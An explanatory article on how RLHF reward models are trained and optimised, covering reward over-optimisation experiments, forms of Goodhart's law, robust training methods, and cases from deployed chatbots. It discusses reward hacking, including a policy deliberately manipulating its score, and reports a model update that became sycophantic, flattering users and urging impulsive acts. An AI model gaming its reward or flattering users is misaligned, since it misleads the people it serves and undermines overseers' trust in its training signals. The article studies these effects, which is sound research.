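# Making learned reward models robust to distribution shift and adversarial inputs

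## How reward models are learned and optimised

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how good the response is. Language model developers use reward models because nobody can write a program that checks whether an answer is helpful or a summary is fair, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and a language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this language model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

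The reward model is the weak point in this process because it learns from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores become unreliable on responses unlike those in the set. Training the policy tends to produce such responses. A robust reward model's scores remain reliable on them, and most attempts to build one borrow from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that predates language models.

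### From comparisons to scores

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of the pipeline, in which people picked the best of four responses. Since then, each comparison has usually consisted of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Both responses typically come from the same starting model, which developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. The judge may be an AI system instead of a person. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this does not change the mathematics, but the reward model then inherits the judge's blind spots.

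To get from pairs to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form that reward models use. Write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any real number, and the formula becomes

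P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model gives one summary a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the first summary. A gap of 0 means an even split and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the logistic loss −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. If people chose the first summary, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they chose the other one, the gap is −1 and the loss is 1.31. The loss is also steeper in the second case (0.73 against 0.27), so misranked pairs change the network most, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

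The reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Lambert reports that developers usually train it for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

Two features of this loss matter for robustness. First, it depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding to the scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that the scores favour. Second, no term in the loss constrains the score of a response that resembles nothing in the data, so that score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

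### Training a policy against the scores

Left alone with a reward model, a policy would drift towards whatever scores highest, however odd. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from a reference policy, normally the model that training started from:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π₀ is the reference policy. KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over responses from π, measured in nats. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from π₀. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

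This objective has an exact solution. With some algebra it becomes a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

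Lowering β magnifies the effect of score differences. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1, the trained policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 (73% to 27%) at β = 1, and by e^10 to 1, about 22,000 to 1, at β = 0.1. A response that the reward model overrates by 1 gains by the same factor as a response that is better by 1, because the formula does not distinguish errors in the score from real quality.

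Developers don't compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over all possible texts. Instead, they sample responses, subtract β ln(π/π₀) from each score, and train the policy on the result with a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Rafailov and colleagues developed an alternative called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They solved the formula for the reward, which gives β ln(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and substituted this into the Bradley-Terry loss. The prompt term cancels because the loss depends only on differences between rewards. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with the reward model implicit in the policy's probabilities.

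### Best-of-n

A reward model can be used without training the policy, by drawing n responses from the reference policy, scoring them, and keeping the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls the result "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". Raising n increases the optimisation pressure, which makes the method convenient for experiments because only one parameter has to be varied.

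Its distance from the reference policy has a well-known formula,

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

If u is the share of the reference policy's probability on responses that score no higher than a given response, then u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a random draw from that policy. The highest-scoring of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n responses. It equals ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u, which is −1/n. The divergence is therefore 0.19 nats for best-of-2, 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. Because the ratio never exceeds n, best-of-16 cannot make any response more than sixteen times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

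For years, papers treated log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which puts it ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the reference, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula overestimates the divergence because further draws repeat responses already sampled. If no response has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. Any exact wording of a response of a paragraph or more is very improbable, so the formula is close enough for such responses at the usual values of n, but it can mislead for one-word answers.

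### The gold-reward experiment

To tell when a policy has begun to exploit its reward model, researchers need to know the true quality of its responses at many points during training. Asking people each time is slow and expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

Their stand-in, the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Each small model's score served as a proxy reward, which they optimised policies to raise, using either PPO or best-of-n. They recorded both the proxy and gold scores as the KL divergence from the starting policy grew. Since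 the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, they shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. They were looking for over-optimisation, in which gold reward rises and then falls while proxy reward keeps climbing.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why the substitution is reasonable in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Human judgement is something like a very large reward model that developers imitate with a smaller one, so training a small network to imitate a large one recreates the same situation. The design has become a standard test bed. For instance, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 8 billion in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*.

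Because the true score of every response is known, experimenters can vary one thing at a time (the proxy's size, the number of comparisons, the method of optimisation) and see how each affects the gap between the true and proxy scores. This design is good at isolating errors that arise because the proxy fails to reproduce its labels.

The experiment cannot capture errors in the labels themselves, because it defines the gold score as the truth. Human judges sometimes reward what only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. They also warn that the reward models may be substantially correlated. Their gold and proxy models are both based on GPT-3, and those of Bukharin and colleagues are both based on Llama 3.1. If the two models make the same error, a policy that exploits it raises both scores and appears to improve, so real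 over-optimisation could be worse than measured. The gold model's labels are also cleaner than human ones, which contain disagreement and carelessness.

### Shift from outside and shift from optimisation

Distribution shift occurs when inputs or preferences differ from those a reward model was trained on. This can happen in two distinct ways.

Some distribution shift would happen even without optimisation, because new users bring new topics or tastes change. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) notes that models are typically trained on a static set of preferences collected under controlled conditions, then serve a different population. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, add that human preferences may drift over time.

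Training the policy also causes distribution shift, because the reward model learns from the starting policy's responses and every training step makes the policy's responses less like those. Ackermann and colleagues show that training may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, its best fit is a compromise that prioritises accuracy on the responses the starting policy produces often. A different compromise would suit the later policy better.

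The policy's own shift is more dangerous than a shift to new topics because optimisation selects for responses that the reward model overrates. A new topic does not arrive because the reward model misjudges it, so the errors there may fall in either direction. Suppose the reward model independently overrates or underrates each of sixteen equally good responses by 1, with equal chance. The average error for a response picked at random is zero, but best-of-16 returns an overrated response unless all sixteen are underrated, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536.

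### Choosing for the worst case

Robust optimisation deals with decisions whose outcome depends on something unknown. It does not assign probabilities to the unknown quantity. One names a set of values that it might take, the uncertainty set, and picks the decision whose worst outcome over that set is best:

minimise over decisions d the maximum over u in U of cost(d, u).

When the aim is to maximise a value, the same idea takes a max-min form. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) credits the approach to Soyster in 1973, though related min-max formulations go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) give the example of an investor who must not lose money under any combination of asset returns in a given set. A larger set lowers the chance of a loss, but it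 usually lowers the expected return too. If the set contains only one point, the problem reduces to ordinary optimisation. Choosing the set takes most of the skill, because a set that is too large leads to decisions too cautious to be useful.

The inner maximisation acts as an adversary that makes the worst permitted choice. For reward models, researchers have put this adversary in three places.

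**In the data distribution.** *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the scheme as a contest: an adversary shifts the test distribution within an uncertainty set to raise the expected loss, and the learner minimises that raised loss. Mandal and colleagues apply it to the Bradley-Terry loss,

min over r of max over D within distance ρ of D₀ of the expected value of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

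where D₀ is the training distribution. They mainly measure distance by total variation, the share of probability that one must move to turn one distribution into the other. With ρ = 0.1 the adversary may take a tenth of the probability away from easy comparisons and pile it onto hard ones. A set like this suits moderate shift from outside. A heavily optimised policy may put most of its probability on responses that the training data barely contains, at a total variation distance near 1, and no usefully small ρ reaches that far.

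**In the reward function.** Here the reward model's training is over, and the policy is what needs protecting. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, solve

max over π of min over r in C of E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where C is a confidence region, a set of reward functions around the fitted one that should contain the true one with high probability. (An ensemble, meaning several reward models trained separately, is another way to gauge how far the fitted one might be off.) *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) does without a hard boundary. Its adversary may pick any reward function in the model class but pays for fitting the preference data badly. Both methods subtract the reward of some baseline responses. In the version without a boundary the subtraction is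 essential: an adversary could otherwise lower every score by the same amount, which costs nothing in fit and says nothing about which response is better.

**In the input.** This version comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers on

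min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, label)],

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for its loss and S for the permitted changes to an image x. The maximum now sits inside the average. An adversary in the data distribution has one budget to spend across the whole dataset, whereas this one may do its worst on every single example.

The idea has to be adapted for text. A small change to a pixel doesn't change an image's label, but swapping one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a response close to the original may not deserve the same score. Bukharin and colleagues drop the requirement of closeness. They count an attack on a reward model as successful if it produces two responses to the same prompt where the reward model scores the first higher and the gold reward scores the second higher.

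## Over-optimisation and how it is measured

Over-optimisation is the regime in which raising the proxy reward further lowers the gold reward. Because the definition depends only on the direction of change, an over-optimised policy may still be much better than the reference policy. A policy may also have a proxy score far above its gold score without being over-optimised yet.

### Why noise alone is not enough

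Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error. Picking the response with the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for a lucky error, so the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests. It still tends to be better than a response with a lower score. Gao and colleagues give the exact relation for the case in which the gold reward and the error both follow normal distributions:

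E[gold | proxy = s] = mean gold + (s − mean proxy) · V/(V + W),

where V is the variance of the gold reward and W is the variance of the error.

With V = 1 and W = 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. A response that scores 1 point above the average proxy reward is then, on average, 0.8 points above the average gold reward, and one that scores 5 points above is, on average, 4 points above. The shortfall grows from 0.2 points to 1, but the gold reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same relation holds when the error is confined to a narrow range, whatever its distribution within that range. If a measured gold curve turns downwards, either the errors have a different distribution from those assumed here, or they depend on the response in a way that optimisation exploits.

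Quality can also level off as optimisation continues, instead of rising more slowly or falling. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the effect weak when further optimisation of a measure becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. Only the strong effect is over-optimisation as defined here. In one of the paper's examples of the weak effect, the score is the sum of quality and error. Quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which each extra unit of error is less likely by a constant factor. Once the score exceeds 1, a score one unit higher is less likely by that same factor at every level of quality. The relative chances of high and low quality therefore don't change, and neither does average quality.

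El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that with normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the goal's, their rule of thumb implies that the correlation remains useful until one selects fewer than about 4 options in a million. For selecting on the measure to do harm, something more is needed, such as extreme errors that are far more common than a normal distribution allows.

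### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that break down when governments use them for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the law covers at least four mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues apply all four to reward models.

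Regressional Goodhart is the case of noise just described. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental form because no inexact measure escapes it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the learned relationship was only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the relationship changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design speed. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. They had seen optimised policies give very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

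In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated in the data, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking skills. Scores on two tests rise together, but each score then predicts the other less well. Length can fail in the same way. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then add length without adding information. In an experiment, extra paragraphs would help at first and later stop helping if the failure were extremal, but would not help at all if it were causal.

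Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The standard illustration is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India, where the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. For reward models, the agent would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its score. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because their models were too weak to carry out such a strategy, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that could. Adversarial Goodhart is easily confused with adversarial examples, but a blind search such as best-of-n can find those without any agent intending to manipulate the score.

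### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the downturn carefully, using the gold-reward experiment. The policy they optimised against each proxy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the policy was not explicitly penalised for moving away from its starting point.

They describe the results in terms of d = √KL. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its square root behaves like a distance. Two formulas fit the gold reward:

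best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. α and β are constants fitted separately to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α determines how steeply gold reward rises at first, and β determines how quickly that rise tapers off.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, which researchers can find by trying enough formulas. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, which is a known flaw. Gao and colleagues tried versions without it, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

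Each formula has a peak where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/(2β), with R = α²/(4β).

In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats, or n ≈ 1,400). The curve is quite flat near the peak, with a gain of 1.2 at both 4 nats (n ≈ 150) and 9 nats (n ≈ 22,000). A developer who raised n from 150 to 22,000 would draw about 150 times as many samples and end up with the same quality, while the proxy reward rose steadily. At 25 nats the gain would be zero.

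For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, which gives a peak at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with R = β · e^(α/β − 1).

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak lies at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. Because β appears in an exponent, lowering it by just 0.1, to 0.3, moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. Predicting where a reinforcement learning run will peak therefore requires a very precise estimate of β, and the safe stopping point for one reward model is a poor guide to where to stop with another.

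The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart, and they think β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart. The claim about β has some support, because a purely regressional proxy of the kind described above could not produce a downturn. However, they did not vary noise and extrapolation separately, so this division is a plausible reading of the curves, but no experiment has isolated the two effects.

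Averages also hide how erratic the process is on a single prompt. Gao and colleagues used a 12-million-parameter proxy for best-of-n selection on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole as a structural vulnerability, with the highest proxy score, 0.95, and a gold score of 0.55. The right answer is a sponge, so both models were wrong to score the pothole answer higher.

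### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α fixed across all sizes and explain the improvement by a fall in β alone. They interpret the falling β as increasing robustness, meaning that a larger proxy is not much better at the start, but its scores remain reliable further from the training data.

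More comparisons helped too, though less predictably. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed barely better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing gives a logistic loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as four passes over 2,000, reduced it to 0.655.

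Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors faster. The larger policy did gain less from optimisation, because it started from a higher level. With only two sizes tested, the result is weak evidence about policies hundreds of times larger.

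KL divergence grows very differently in best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, each step builds on the last, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needed far more KL divergence both to reach its peak gold reward and to pass it. A policy can also drift in ways that increase KL divergence without changing the gold or proxy reward. KL divergence is thus useful for tracking progress within one method but not for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

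Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, the usual safeguard against over-optimisation. With the penalty, the policy converged at a smaller KL divergence, but its gold reward was the same as that of an unpenalised policy at that divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also widened the gap between the two scores, because it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

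### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation still occurs with DPO and two relatives, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against those in the dataset.

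With all three methods, the share of comparisons the policy won rose and then fell as it moved further from the reference, which is the familiar pattern of over-optimisation. With loose constraints, most runs did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and got worse from there.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d = √KL, the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment confirms that win rates rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, and that √KL is a useful scale, but it doesn't show which of the two formulas is right.

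Model size made a large difference here. The 1-billion-parameter model showed over-optimisation almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none. This may be consistent with Gao's finding that policy size hardly matters. In direct methods, the same network serves as policy and implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in Gao's experiment too.

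Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference policy makes A and B equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also makes them equally likely. The trained policy can do this by giving A and B half the probability each. It can also put almost all the probability on C, which no label covers, and split the rest equally between A and B. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so there are many ways to move probability onto unlabelled responses without raising the loss. In a small simulated task trained on a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability onto responses outside the data.

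Among models of a given size, they also found no discernible relationship between the implicit reward model's ranking accuracy and the quality of the policy. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that separate reward models with equal test loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their combination of size and data. Neither result justifies treating accuracy on ordinary comparisons as a measure of robustness.

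### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how much gold reward a policy can gain from M comparisons with a KL budget of K nats, and how K should depend on M.

Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The reference policy ignores rewards and so earns μ on average. For any policy that uses the comparisons, the expected gain Δ over the reference policy satisfies

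Δ ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The formula combines two separate limits, and whichever is tighter applies.

The KL limit rests on a standard inequality. For any quantity f, its average under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the second. Let f be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, for some positive number t. Under the reference policy, that reward is an ordinary normal draw, and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). Hence

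tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the tightest bound, yields Δ ≤ σ√(2K). Gao and colleagues saw this square-root growth at the start of their curves.

For the data limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. All gain must therefore come from responses that are both in the data and relevant to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. At best, the policy picks the best of them, or an average response if they are all worse than average. Let Z be the resulting gain. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives the previous inequality with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t completes the proof.

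As an example with invented numbers, let σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000. Then 2pM = 2,000, and its natural logarithm is 7.6. The gain cannot exceed 3.9 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 7.6 nats does not raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 4.4 standard deviations and justify a KL budget 2.3 nats larger.

The paper also constructs a policy whose gain comes near the upper bound. The construction compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses up the M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy randomly draws as many of the relevant responses as the KL budget allows and returns the highest-ranked one. When both the KL budget and the data are large, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. The result also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each response's share of comparisons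 won replacing the exact ranking.

The bound predicts a plateau. In the construction, the proxy reward of each response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's average gold reward then equals its average proxy reward, so extra optimisation may be useless but never does harm. Such a proxy would give an average score to any response if the comparisons provided no information about it. Trained networks do not generally do this, and a downturn like Gao's must come from the ways they fall short of this ideal.

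The independence assumption is the model's weakest point. Real reward models generalise, so a comparison between two poems affects the score of a third. The model accounts for this only through p, a crude measure of how much the data for one prompt overlaps with the data for another.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a larger version of Gao's experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 training prompts, they sampled 600 responses and formed 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they applied best-of-n for many values of n and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. They repeated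 the analysis with exponential tilting, which imitates ideal reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled responses using the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

They fitted each series of ten proxies with a constant plus a multiple of some function of M. The table shows the share of variance (R²) that each of four functions explained in some of the settings.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
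|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the advantage of √log M is statistically significant at conventional levels. For the smallest proxy, no difference between the two is statistically significant, although log M fits slightly better with noisy labels.

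The narrow margin is expected, because √log M is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the two curves meet at both ends of this range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. Much larger datasets would separate them. Another 500-fold increase in data would bring as much improvement as the first under log M, but about three quarters as much under √log M.

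If the gain from more data is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, collecting more comparisons of the same kind gives a developer little extra room for optimisation. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55 (using natural logarithms), an increase of only about 40%.

The law held even with noisy labels and gold rewards that were not normally distributed. In the noisy setting, 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones, and the fits were only a little looser. The gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that the researchers examined.

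Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest proxy dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The measured gains may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. With at most 8,192 responses per prompt, best-of-n could not go beyond 8 nats, and the experiment could not have detected a later peak. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human judgements, and they name both as next steps.

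### Two cases from deployed models

Outside the laboratory there is no gold reward, so the evidence comes mostly from companies' own accounts. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI fully released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model markedly more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

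The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Offline evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model, had generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update anyway. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data that had entered the reward, so they were unlikely to detect an error in it.

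Many accounts of reward hacking cite this episode, but it is much weaker evidence about the mechanism than the experiments above. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It published no runs in which it removed one change at a time, and no curve of quality against optimisation. It had also altered the mixture of rewards, which would change a model's behaviour even under mild optimisation. The ratings may also have been at fault. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a reward model that predicted their clicks perfectly would reward flattery too. Gao's experiment rules out that kind of error by design.

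A later case is less serious, but its cause was traced in more detail. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept growing with later models. The company found that its optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. It then compared outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

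Unlike the account of GPT-4o, this comparison holds the task fixed and points to one signal. It still does not show over-optimisation in the strict sense, because OpenAI did not measure whether overall quality fell as the reward rose. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without it, a kind of spread that the gold-reward experiments do not show. The company attributes this to the later use of some rewarded outputs as training examples, which made the habit more common still. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add a written instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

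## What distribution shift does to a reward model

In most of the experiments so far, optimisation selected for responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers can also test a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons that differ from its training data. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the shift rather than from a policy exploiting the model's errors.

### Prompts, responses and preferences

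A comparison arises in three steps: someone writes a prompt x, one or two models produce the responses y₁ and y₂, and a judge picks one. Its probability is the product of three factors,

P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(y₁ preferred | x, y₁, y₂),

and each factor can change while the other two stay the same.

Prompt shift is a change in the distribution of prompts. A reward model might learn from questions about cooking and then have to score answers about tax. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes this from response shift, in which the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different distribution, for instance because another model writes them. Training a policy also causes a response shift, and *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes this shift as a common problem in RLHF.

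Preference shift is a change in the third factor. The prompt and both responses stay the same, but judges now favour the other response. For example, users who liked long explanations on a computer may want short ones on a phone.

It can be hard to tell a prompt shift from a preference shift. Suppose a company trains a reward model on the judgements of hobby programmers and then opens its assistant to hospital pharmacists. The pharmacists ask about drug interactions, which is a prompt shift. They also want two terse lines, whereas the hobbyists liked friendly tutorials. This could be a preference shift, but hobbyists might also want terse answers about drug interactions. The existing comparisons cannot settle the question because the two groups have no prompts in common. The company would have to ask both groups to judge the same pairs of answers.

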